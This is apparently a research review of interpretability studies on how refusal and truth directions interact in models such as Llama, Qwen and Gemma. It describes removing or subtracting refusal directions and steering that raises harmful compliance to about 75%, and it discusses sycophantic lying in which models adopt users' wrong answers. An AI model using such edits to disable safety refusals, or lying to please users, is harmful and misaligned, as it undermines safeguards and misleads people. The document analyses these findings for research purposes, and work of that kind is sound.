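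An ordinary question about an invented person contains little dangerous content, so v·x may be small. Suppose it is 2, the cosine k·v is 0.19, and m is 10. Removal then lowers the knowledge reading by 0.38, and subtraction lowers it by 1.9, five times as much. Strong subtraction could therefore do damage even when the overlap is harmless under removal. Subtraction can also push the model past neutral on a harmless question, making it more likely to comply than on any normal prompt.

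The difference between models may matter just as much. When Kabir and Tiganj removed the refusal direction rather than subtracting it, Qwen became more willing to go along with things that don't exist, while Llama became slightly less so. Aaliyan's Llama also kept its knowledge refusals. So far, weakening safety refusals has also weakened knowledge refusals in Qwen models, whether researchers subtracted the direction or removed it, but not in the two Llama models where they removed it. One possible reason is that Llama is more inclined by default to decline questions it can't answer, as it did with questions about recent events. But Joad and colleagues found that about half of Llama's non-safety refusals disappeared along with the safety direction, so it is too early to generalize by model family.

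Running both interventions on the same Qwen and Llama models, with Son and colleagues' sets of four prompts, would separate these explanations. The test should count invented answers as well as refusals. If knowledge refusals persisted in both models after removal but not after subtraction, the strength of the intervention would be the main explanation. If they persisted in Llama but not in Qwen, whichever intervention was used, the two models would have to connect ignorance to refusal in different ways, and testing a safety edit on one would be weak evidence of its effect on the other.

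## Is truth represented separately from the decision to refuse?

Truthfulness includes both admitting ignorance and preferring true statements to false ones when the model does answer. The case for machinery separate from refusal is stronger for this preference. Models seem to learn the difference between true and false statements mainly in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and to learn most of their refusal afterwards. In the closest available measurements, the relevant directions are also nearly perpendicular. But no published study seems to have measured the angle between a truth direction and the standard refusal direction, and even a right angle would not prove that truth and refusal are independent.

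### What carries over from a base model to its chat version

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models, which have only been pretrained, with chat models made from them by further training (post-training). It tests whether a direction computed in the base model still works in the chat model. If it does, post-training has probably left that part of the model mostly unchanged.

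Truth directions transferred almost perfectly from the base model to the chat model. Du and colleagues trained probes on short true and false statements about five topics, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means, and tested them on a sixth. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on its own activations were right 92.7% of the time on average, and probes trained on the base model's activations were right 93.2% of the time.

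Steering gave the same result. Without steering, the chat model judged the statement "The city of Paris is in China" to be "FALSE" with near certainty. When the researchers added a truth direction, it answered "TRUE" with a probability of 0.94, whether the direction came from the chat model or the base model.

Refusal directions mostly did not carry over. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each chat model declined.

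| Chat model | Unedited | Its own refusal direction removed | The base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

Adding directions to make the models decline harmless requests produced a similar pattern. Llama's own direction made it decline all of them, while the base model's direction made it decline 8%. The very small Qwen model is an exception in the table, since removing the base model's direction worked almost as well as removing its own.

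However, the truth and refusal tests are not quite comparable. The base and chat models received the same plain statements in the truth tests but differently formatted requests in the refusal tests. For Llama, the two refusal directions also came from different positions in the prompt. Some of the difference between the base and chat refusal directions could therefore reflect format. Gemma is better evidence because the base model's format closely imitated the chat format and both directions came from the same position. Its base direction still had little effect.

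A base model may also refuse too rarely to have a meaningful refusal direction. Base Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17%. A direction that barely affects refusal in its own model is unlikely to control refusal in another. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but post-training may create most of it.

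They also compared where the models store facts. They fed a model a false statement, replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from a true statement, and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". The positions that influenced the answer were nearly the same in Llama's base and chat versions, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model almost always worked when inserted into the chat model, but the reverse often failed. So post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model can't use.

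### Confidence and entropy neurons

Post-training often makes models overconfident. One possible cause is a change in entropy neurons, which are last-layer neurons that raise or lower a model's confidence in its next token with little effect on which token it ranks first. They could affect both refusal and truthfulness because they act on every answer.

To find entropy neurons, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then picked the ten whose direct effects varied least across the vocabulary. In five comparisons between base and post-trained models, eight to ten of the ten neurons were the same, and their weights had hardly changed. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

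That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the comparison covered the neurons' weights but not their activity. A neuron with unchanged weights will still have a different effect if earlier layers activate it more. The result rules out the simplest explanation, that post-training replaces these neurons or rewrites their output weights.

### What follows if models learn truth first

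If a model can tell true statements from false ones before it has learned to refuse, its representation of truth can't have required a trained refusal direction. Removing that direction should then leave most factual knowledge in place, which fits the small changes in knowledge test scores.

Truth and refusal may still overlap in the finished chat model, because chat training can connect a new behaviour to an old representation. It seems to have done this in Gemma, where it linked existing features for unfamiliar names to knowledge refusals.

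A model that learns to represent the truth in pretraining does not necessarily learn to *state* it. A base model that represents a popular myth as false may still continue a text with the myth, because people often write it. Post-training may teach the model to correct the user instead, and this habit could share machinery with refusal even if the representation of truth does not.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training isn't sharp for refusal either. Earlier work that Du and colleagues cite found that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models, so some of the machinery that responds to them must already exist there. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) found that base Qwen models detect harmful requests at least as well as their chat versions, and that the signal survives removal of the refusal direction. (The experiments covered only Qwen models.)

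Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in late layers, and *LLM-VA* (2026) found angles of about 90° between the directions for judging a request benign and deciding to answer it. Post-training may therefore do more to connect models' existing judgements of harm to refusal than to teach them what is harmful.

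*The Alignment Veto* (2025) offers behavioural evidence for a similar view, that training blocks some answers without destroying the knowledge behind them. The paper calls this "gating rather than erasure". It compares models' answers to culturally sensitive questions across the stages of training. Refusals became more common, but the average accuracy score on the questions models still answered rose from about 0.48 in base models to 0.66 in fully trained ones. However, the score leaves out the refused questions. If models mostly refused questions they would have got wrong, accuracy on the rest would rise even if they had lost some knowledge.

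### Is there one truth direction?

Du and colleagues tested only plain factual statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a much wider range, mainly in the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. They began with five types of truth:

- Definitional, such as a triangle having three sides
- Empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- Logical, such as a valid chain of inferences
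- Fictional, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor
- Ethical, such as telling a jury the correct information

Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the other four. They mostly failed on two kinds of lying, where their AUROC was about 0.55, barely above chance.

In the first kind, sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question and recorded its answer. They then asked again, adding that the user had, for example, a PhD in the subject and believed a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. In the second kind, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers counted the *true* statements as lies.

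Because the labels were reversed for the second kind, a probe that tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0. The probe scored near 0.5 instead, so the instruction to play a dishonest character left an otherwise good probe almost unable to separate true statements from false ones.

The sycophancy result has a possible flaw. A model that changes its answer after hearing from an expert may have been persuaded, in which case it isn't lying and a probe that finds no lie is correct. Probes trained on the sycophancy data separated the two groups almost perfectly, so there is some internal difference, but it could be that the user contradicted the model's original answer.

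A probe trained on all the data worked well everywhere, including on both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that models contain truth directions that range from ones that work on everything to ones that work on only one type of statement. This would explain why some earlier studies found a universal truth direction and others found that probes didn't transfer.

The model may not use the general direction, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues steered along general and specific directions and measured the effect on log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer) for 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by only about 1.05. Ying and colleagues suggest this may be because a probe can combine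 several separate signals into one accurate reading even if the model never combines them.

Their results also limit what Du and colleagues' comparison can show. Probes trained on the other truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. So post-training preserves the truth direction for statements about cities and animals, but it changes how truth is represented when the user wants a different answer, which is also when a correction most resembles a refusal.

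Sycophancy and other lying aren't completely separate even in chat models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined the 20 attention heads most important to both behaviours in each of six models. A head's outputs during sycophancy and during lying had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 to 0.81, although a few heads' outputs pointed in opposite directions.

### A better way to compare probes

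Ordinary cosines explained only 56% of the variation in how well Ying and colleagues' probes transferred. Llama's activations had 8,192 dimensions, but the data varied substantially along fewer than 100. Two probes can agree on those 100 and differ randomly on the rest, which gives them a low cosine even though they classify everything in the same way. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each dimension by how much the test data varied along it. For probes with weights a and b, and a matrix Σ holding the covariances of the test activations, the weighted cosine is

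aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The formula explained 98% of the variation in transfer. But it is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, so the close fit is less surprising than it sounds. If one probe is nearly always right, another whose readings correlate strongly with it will usually be right too.

The weighted measure would still be useful for refusal. An ordinary cosine gives the same value for all prompts, but the weighted measure would show whether activations that score as more truthful also tend to score as more refusal-like on the prompts that matter, such as TruthfulQA questions.

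### Cones of truth directions

Models may not represent the truth of even simple facts with a single direction. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for truth cones using the method Wollschläger and colleagues had used to find refusal cones. A cone here is the set of all directions made by adding positive amounts of a few directions at right angles to each other. The researchers asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They searched for directions whose removal turned "Yes" into "No" on true statements and whose addition turned "No" into "Yes" on false ones, with little effect on replies to ordinary instructions.

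The table shows how often removing a direction drawn at random from the cone made a truthful answer untruthful, as a percentage.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

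In the larger models, the directions that control these answers span at least five dimensions. Results for the smaller models are less clear. Qwen 3B did better with four dimensions than with two, but a four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, so the two-dimensional search probably missed a better pair of directions.

A more serious problem is that every true statement in this test had the answer "Yes". A direction that made the model say "No" to everything would also get a perfect score in the table, even if it had nothing to do with truth. Du and colleagues' steering with "TRUE" and "FALSE" has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues could check this by asking "Is this statement false?", which reverses the answers. The distinction matters for refusal because corrections and refusals could plausibly share a general direction for "No".

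If truth does occupy several dimensions, a right angle between refusal and one truth direction doesn't rule out overlap with the others. For k truth directions at right angles to each other, whose cosines with the refusal direction are c₁ to cₖ, the share of the refusal direction's length that lies in their space is

√(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²)

Five cosines of 0.1 together give a share of 0.22, about five times the 0.04 expected for a random direction in 2,560 dimensions, even though each cosine looks small on its own.

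### What an intact probe leaves open

Even when a probe can read information from a model perfectly, the model may make little use of it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma that separated real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but Gemma still made up facts about most of the invented ones.

The formula for projecting out a refusal direction v shows how an edit could change a model's answers without affecting a probe. The truth reading of an activation x falls by (v·t)(v·x), where t is the truth direction. For a true statement with activation a and a false one with activation b, the gap between their truth readings therefore changes by

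−(v·t)(v·(a − b))

Removing the refusal direction doesn't change the gap between two statements' truth readings if their refusal readings are the same, however large the cosine between the truth and refusal directions. Suppose a true statement has a truth reading of 3, a false one has a truth reading of 1, both have a refusal reading of 10, and the cosine is 0.19. Removing the refusal direction lowers the truth readings to 1.1 and −0.9. They are still 2 apart, so a newly trained probe would separate the statements as easily as before. But if later layers classify only readings above 2 as true, the edited model would no longer classify the true statement as true.

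Another reason for caution is that a model may represent truth redundantly. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their data, removed its direction, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until they had five directions at right angles to each other, and all five classified truth well. Removing one direction that a model relies on could therefore damage its answers while a new probe could still classify truth from the remaining directions. The nearly unchanged probe scores in the July experiment (0.873 before the edit and 0.867 after) are compatible with the model keeping its knowledge but no longer using all of it.

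*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured both probe accuracy and behaviour for moral judgement. Removing the refusal direction left probes for moral content at 100% accuracy in all three models tested. In one of them, OLMo-3, the score for the model's own moral judgements also changed little, from 0.73 before the edit to 0.75 after. Only about a tenth of the removed direction's length lay in the space that represented moral content.

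This is better evidence of separation than the probe alone, but a small loss could have gone undetected. The behavioural test had only 48 scenarios, so chance could easily move a score by six points, about twice the average fall on TruthfulQA. Perfect probe accuracy doesn't rule out a loss either, because the signal could weaken considerably before the probe made a mistake.

A more direct test would be to steer the original and edited models along the same truth direction and compare how much their answers change. If the edited model's answers changed just as much, its later layers would still be using that direction. Du and colleagues have already used this method to compare base and chat models.

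### The closest measurements of the angle

Du and colleagues computed both a truth direction and a refusal direction in the same Llama models, but compared each only with its counterpart in another version of the model. They could have calculated the angle between the truth and refusal directions with one more line of arithmetic.

The closest substitute is a study by Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*. They trained one probe on each attention head to distinguish true from false answers in TruthfulQA, and another to distinguish harmless from harmful replies in human-rated conversations. For each property, they kept the 15% of heads whose probes were most accurate. For heads on both lists, they measured the angle between the two probes' directions.

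| Model | Heads on both lists | Average angle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | about 94° |
| Qwen3 8B | 116 | about 87° |

These angles correspond to cosines of about −0.07 and 0.05. A head's output in these models has 128 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about ±0.09, so the averages are consistent with unrelated directions. An average near 90° could also come from a mix of heads with angles well above and well below 90°. Ma and colleagues report that the angle is close to 90° in most heads but reaches up to about 120° in a few. In a head at 120°, strengthening one property would noticeably weaken the other.

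The number of shared heads is more striking than the angles. Llama's two lists have 95 heads in common. Each list contains about 154 heads (15% of 1,024), and two random lists of that length would share about 23. Qwen's lists share 116 heads, compared with about 26 expected by chance. Truthfulness and harmlessness therefore seem to use many of the same heads but different directions within them. This much overlap is hard to reconcile with the paper's theoretical argument, which assumes that few heads are shared. Some heads may be on both lists only because they carry a lot of information in general.

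Ma and colleagues then suppressed the truthfulness heads in Llama, which lowered its TruthfulQA score from 0.61 to 0.14. Suppressing the same number of random heads lowered it to about 0.40. Suppressing the heads for either property also affected the other. In this respect the two properties are entangled even though their directions are at right angles, but suppressing a head removes everything it carries, not only those two directions.

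The paper's check for general damage looks unreliable. Llama's error in predicting ordinary text was 10.14 before the intervention and stayed the same with either the truthfulness heads or random heads suppressed. Suppressing random heads lowered the TruthfulQA score by 20 points, so it ought to have changed ordinary prediction at least slightly. The suppression may not have been active during that check.

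Ma and colleagues also didn't measure refusal directly. People may judge a reply more harmless because it is kind or offers safe advice, not because it refuses. Refusal itself has more than one direction. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.10 between a direction computed from refused harmful requests and one computed from refused harmless requests. Researchers who report an angle between truth and refusal would need to say which refusals they used.

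*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a direction associated with the words "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Its cosine with the refusal direction was about −0.09. This is further indirect evidence that factual representations lie mostly outside the refusal direction, though the direction measured here may have more to do with confidence than with truth.

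### Would the angle predict the loss of truthfulness?

No study seems to have tested whether models with a larger cosine between their truth and refusal directions lose more truthfulness when refusal is weakened. Results for other behaviours suggest the cosine alone would be a poor predictor. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* measured the cosine between the directions for detecting an invented entity and for refusing to answer. It was near zero in all four models tested, yet their behaviour ranged from nearly always inventing an answer to always refusing. Llama refused correctly, so some signal that an entity was invented must have reached its decision by a route the cosine did not capture.

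In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether overlap between behaviours predicts side effects, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They studied sycophancy and several categories of refusal, such as copyright and deception, and represented each behaviour by two dimensions instead of one. They then removed one behaviour's dimensions and measured how much this changed the model's preference between refusing and complying for another. Pairs with more overlap tended to affect each other more, but some pairs with high overlap had weak effects and some with low overlap had strong ones. Effects could also be much stronger in one direction than the other. The alignment of a behaviour's dimensions with the final decision helped to predict the size of its side effects.

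Sharma and colleagues' measure of overlap probably understates what geometry can predict. They removed the dimensions most closely related to the decision to refuse before calculating the overlap, but their interventions used the original dimensions, with the decision still included. If two behaviours affected each other mainly through the decision, the measure would miss the connection.

Directions with a small cosine similarity can also have the same effect on behaviour. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, two directions 81° apart had indistinguishable effects. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction changes how strongly a model expresses another at right angles to it.

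*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that steering a model along a direction that made its answers more factual also made it comply with more harmful requests. This is the strongest reason to expect a connection between truth and refusal, even though their directions are nearly at right angles.

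## Does making a model more truthful make it refuse less?

Making a model more truthful can make it refuse less, at least in Llama 3 8B. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud and colleagues raised that model's TruthfulQA score in three ways, and each time it complied with harmful requests more often. They attribute this to attention heads that support both falsehoods and refusals. The side effect is too large to be noise, but the explanation is much less certain. The result is also puzzling because weakening refusal has lowered TruthfulQA scores, which suggests that truthfulness and refusal should rise and fall together.

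### Three ways to raise the score

Two of the methods already existed. In inference-time intervention (ITI), researchers train a probe on each attention head to separate true answers from false ones. While the model writes, they shift the outputs of the heads with the best probes towards the true side. In TruthX, researchers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and reconstructs them. They find a direction in the compressed space that separates truthful answers from untruthful ones, and move the model's activations along it.

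Both methods made models comply with more of the harmful requests in AdvBench and StrongReject. A classifier model judged whether each reply was safe. With ITI, the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters complied with 26.0%, 8.9% and 20.6% of AdvBench requests, and with 13.7%, 23.6% and 8.3% of StrongReject requests. There is no clear trend with size, since the 13B model complied least often on AdvBench but most often on StrongReject.

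For the third method, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small add-on to Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. The add-on had only one dimension, so everything it learned went into a single direction. Adding that direction should make the model hallucinate (make things up) more, and subtracting it should make the model more truthful. The table gives percentages, with TruthfulQA measured on held-out questions.

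| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

At the strongest push, accuracy has nearly doubled and the model complies with three quarters of AdvBench.

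### Truth, or readiness to answer?

The direction might make the model more truthful, or it might only make it more likely to give an informative answer. The accuracy figures can't show which because the paper doesn't define them. The paper also reports that unedited Llama 3 8B scores 34.8 and 52.8 on the two standard multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, so the 14.4 must come from a different scoring method.

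An answer may count only if it is both correct and informative, in which case a cautious model would lose points whenever it hedged or declined. Suppose the model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right. After steering, it answers 78 and gets 26 right. Its accuracy over all 100 questions rises from 15% to 26%, close to the real figures, but its false answers rise from 15 to 52. These numbers are invented but consistent with the table.

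An example in the paper strengthens the suspicion. A user asks about crime rates among ethnic groups, and the ordinary model declines. The reply that Mahmoud and colleagues present as truthful gives rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six rates have 44 just before the decimal point, as in 2,444.9 and 1,344.9. Real statistics would almost never show that pattern, so the model very probably made them up. The reply is therefore no more truthful than a refusal, although it is more informative.

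But the direction probably doesn't represent a habit of contradicting people. True answers on TruthfulQA start with "No" more often than false ones, so pushing the model away from false answers could have made it more negative in general. It would then have refused more, but it refused less.

An experiment could test this by scoring free-form answers at each intervention strength separately for truth and informativeness, as the original TruthfulQA does, and counting refusals. Questions about invented people would also help, because a more truthful model should admit ignorance about them at least as often as before, while a model that is merely more willing to answer should make up more answers.

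### Missing controls

Mahmoud and colleagues don't report steering with random directions, so we can't tell whether refusal fails because of what this direction represents or because any change of that size would break it. They compare learned features with random ones only when they test their method for repairing the trade-off.

Testing a push of +4 towards hallucination would be just as useful, but the table stops at +1. If +4 also broke refusal, the cause would be the size of the push and not the truthfulness. At +1, harmful compliance fell from 0.8% to 0.2%, or about three requests in 500, and StrongReject didn't change.

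Random directions alone wouldn't be an adequate control either. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, for random directions and for directions learned from a model told to fabricate. At one strength, six random directions gave perplexities between 5.7 and 5.9, while a direction learned from activations at the end of the prompt gave 13.9 and one learned from the response gave 276. A learned direction can therefore do severe general damage at a strength where random ones do little. Someone who compared only refusal rates would conclude that the learned direction was specific to refusal, when it was just more destructive.

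Some of the steered Llama replies look damaged. One opens with the non-word "I'm't", which reads like a blend of "I'm happy to" and "I can't". But the text that follows is mostly fluent, so the model hadn't broken down completely.

### Why does the harm come so late?

Between strengths 0 and −2, accuracy rises by 1.2 points and harmful compliance on AdvBench rises by 1.4 points. At the next step, accuracy rises by another 4.6 points and harmful compliance by another 25.7 points.

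A threshold would produce some of this pattern. If Llama 3 refuses AdvBench requests by a wide margin, a weak push narrows the margin without changing any replies, while a stronger push stops the model from refusing many requests at about the same strength. In that case, weak pushes do more harm than they appear to, and measuring the probability of a refusal instead of counting refusals would reveal the damage at lower strengths.

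A threshold probably doesn't fully explain the rise in harmful compliance. If every step lowered the log-odds of refusal by the same amount, the odds of harmful compliance would rise by the same factor at each step. From 0 to −5, the factors are about 1.5, 1.9, 17, 5.7 and 1.4, though the first two are very rough because they are based on only 4 to 11 requests. The factor of 17 suggests that something else begins to happen at around −3. The biggest gain in TruthfulQA accuracy comes in the same step, which is consistent with a general change in how the model answers.

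Many researchers reject pushes that change a model's ordinary outputs too much. Siu and colleagues normally discard any setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on harmless prompts. When they dropped this limit, steering against hallucination or refusal became more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. It is unclear which rows of the Llama table would pass such a limit. If only the first few pushes passed, there would be almost no trade-off at usable strengths, but also almost no gain in truthfulness.

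### Heads that support both falsehood and refusal

To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much each attention head favours a wrong answer over a right one. They removed the head's contribution and recorded how far the log-probability of each answer fell. The contrastive influence of head h is

C = [log P(wrong) − log P₋ₕ(wrong)] − [log P(right) − log P₋ₕ(right)]

where P₋ₕ is the probability without the head. If removing a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, then C is 0.4 and the head supports the wrong answer. They call such heads hallucination heads. With harmful requests, they used the same method to compare a refusal with a harmful reply and find the heads that support refusal.

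They found "a notable overlap" between hallucination heads and refusal heads. In the steered model, both kinds of heads had less influence, and heads that support correct answers had more. This is the best evidence that the direction is related to truth, because the model had to choose between two options and couldn't decline. They conclude that the same heads promote falsehoods and refusals, so suppressing these heads reduces both.

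However, the paper reports neither the size of the overlap nor the lengths of the two lists. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random lists of 143 heads would have about 20 in common. The follow-up test used the top 20 shared heads, and long lists could share that many by chance.

The question format may also have created some of the overlap. Both searches required the model to answer with only the letter A or B. A head that converts the selected option into its letter would promote a false answer or a refusal, whichever the model had selected. It could therefore appear on both lists even if it had nothing to do with truthfulness or refusal in particular.

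For harmful requests, Mahmoud and colleagues used 157 StrongReject prompts (about half the set) on which their direction had already overcome refusal. This adds to the problem, because heads that the direction affects are more likely to matter for those prompts than for harmful requests in general.

They then replaced the activations of the 20 shared heads and found that harmful compliance rose considerably. But they also increased the relative contribution of heads that don't support refusal, which could have caused much of the rise. They report no comparison with 20 random heads, or with 20 refusal heads outside the overlap. They tested only harmful requests. If the shared heads also promote falsehoods, the same change should have made the model more truthful, and measuring that would have tested the explanation much more directly.

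Other papers have compared removing refusal heads with removing random heads, and their results conflict. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that removing refusal heads weakened refusal significantly more than removing random heads did, as measured by probe scores. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found almost no effect. Removing up to 20 safety heads changed at most one refusal in each model, out of 39 for a Mistral model, 49 for a Llama 3 model and 50 for a Gemma model. Removing 20 random heads changed none. This shows that removing 20 apparent safety heads does not always break refusal, though it isn't a failed replication because the paper selected its heads by a different method. The extra boost that Mahmoud and colleagues gave to other heads therefore needs a separate test.

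### Can separate heads control separate properties?

If truthfulness and refusal depend on different heads, it should be possible to improve one without much damage to the other. Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, tried to control three properties of Llama 2 13B through separate heads:

- Correcting a false premise, such as the claim that the sun rises in the west
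- Declining to state a preference, for example between capitalism and socialism
- Answering harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program)

To find the heads, they used pairs of prompts that differ only slightly, such as the Python question with "kill" or with "stop". They ran the model on one prompt, replaced a single head's output with its output from the other prompt, and held the other heads fixed. They counted a head as important if this changed the answer a lot. They then shifted the important heads' outputs from the distribution typical of the unwanted behaviour to the one typical of the desired behaviour.

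| Share of questions handled as intended | No control | One property at a time | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises corrected | 76.6% | 89.5% | 86.1% |
| Preferences withheld | 10.8% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| Harmless questions answered | 67.0% | 96.0% | 88.5% |

Controlling all three properties together kept most of the gains. But combining them into one direction per layer, by averaging or by merging the data, lowered all three scores below those of the unedited model.

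Joint control left safety refusal almost intact, raising the share of AdvBench requests that the model answered unsafely from 0.6% to 1.7%. Mahmoud and colleagues found 8.9% harmful compliance when they applied ITI to the same model. The judges and truth tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but a model can correct more falsehoods without a large loss of refusal.

Joint control also pushed the model to decline questions about preferences, which may have made up for some of the lost refusal. Controlling only the third property, excessive caution, led to 2.7% harmful compliance, more than controlling all three. Xiao and colleagues don't report AdvBench results for controlling false premises alone, which would be the most relevant results here.

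They also compared the 50 most important heads for each property. The lists for false premises and excessive caution shared 2 heads. Llama 2 13B has 1,600 heads, so two random lists of 50 would share 1.6 on average. The lists for withholding preferences and excessive caution shared 7, more than four times that average. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these heads contribute to the decision whether to refuse, which seems plausible, since both tests depend on that decision.

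The check with random heads undermines the claim that specific heads are responsible for correcting falsehoods. Controlling random heads raised the share of false premises corrected to 84.7%, compared with 85.2% for the chosen heads in the same test, a difference of one question out of 209. The chosen heads clearly mattered for the other two properties, where random heads changed the scores by at most two points. So the method improved truthfulness with little loss of refusal, but perhaps not because it found the heads responsible for truthfulness.

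The low overlap also looks inconsistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that truthfulness and harmlessness shared about 60% of their selected heads. The selection method probably explains much of the difference, because Ma and colleagues chose heads by probe accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues did the same, the false-premise list shared more than 30% of its heads with the others. Many heads contain information about several properties, but fewer of them change the answer when a researcher intervenes. Noise may also have lowered the overlap, because the search by intervention used only ten pairs of prompts per property, and noisy lists overlap less than accurate ones.

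### Other tests of the trade-off

Siu and colleagues steered three models against hallucination with five methods and measured the effects on many other behaviours. Successful steering generally had few side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, two methods improved accuracy on factual questions by roughly half, but one also reduced hallucinations about a text supplied in the prompt, while the other increased them. Because side effects vary this much between methods, they must depend partly on the particular steering direction, not only on truthfulness itself.

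They did find one case much like the trade-off. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to handle supplied texts better made it partly willing to answer harmful requests, even when they steered only on prompts that resembled the target task. About half of the training examples for the steering direction taught the model to abstain when a text lacked the answer. So steering meant partly to encourage knowledge refusal weakened safety refusal, which is hard to explain if the two always increase and decrease together.

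In *ARREST*, Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026) treat factual errors and unsafe replies as the same kind of failure, rather than assuming that fixing one worsens the other. They describe both as a drift of the activations away from where they should be, and train a small external network to correct it. But the network's training target for facts is the model's activations when the prompt contains the correct answer, while its target for safety is the activations of a safety-trained model. The same method can correct both failures even if they have different causes.

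### The conflict of signs

Removing the refusal direction lowers TruthfulQA scores, yet steering towards truthful answers lowers refusal. A simple overlap between the two directions can't easily produce both results. As in the earlier calculations, removing a refusal direction v from an activation x changes its reading along a truth direction t by −(v·t)(v·x). Adding mt to x changes its refusal reading by m(v·t).

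Suppose that v·x is positive. If v·t is also positive, removing refusal lowers truth, but adding truth raises refusal. If v·t is negative, adding truth lowers refusal, but removing refusal raises truth. Either sign of v·t matches one of the two experiments and contradicts the other.

There is an exception if v·x is negative on TruthfulQA questions. With v·t = −0.2 and v·x = −5, removing v changes the truth reading by −1, and adding t still lowers refusal. A harmless question may well have a negative refusal reading, since zero is not necessarily neutral. For this reason, one method in the benchmark by Siu and colleagues resets the reading to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero. If negative readings explain the conflict, resetting should reduce truthfulness much less than removal does, because the readings on ordinary questions would hardly change.

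Mahmoud and colleagues propose that safety training suppresses factual knowledge along with harmful replies. That may be true of sensitive questions that a model declines even though it knows a harmless answer, but it isn't true in general. If it were, weakening refusal should release the suppressed facts and raise TruthfulQA scores. Instead, removing the refusal direction from models lowered their scores in all 22 comparisons.

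A shared readiness to assert things fits the results better. A model without its refusal direction would answer more freely and make more things up, as the edited Qwen did when it named a composer for "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The steered Llama 3 might also answer more freely, and its score would rise if the scoring rewards informative answers. The same change would then look like a loss of truthfulness in one model and a gain in the other. But readiness to answer can't by itself explain the losses in multiple-choice tests, where models can't decline. To explain those, the shared readiness would have to include going along with a popular belief or the premise of a question.

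A link between refusing and contradicting would be more plausible in the multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't easily explain the Llama 3 result, where steering away from common misconceptions reduced refusal. The link may still matter for other interventions. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering a model towards disagreement reduced its agreement with facts by 20%. It suggests that the steering direction might partly activate refusal, but nobody has tested this.

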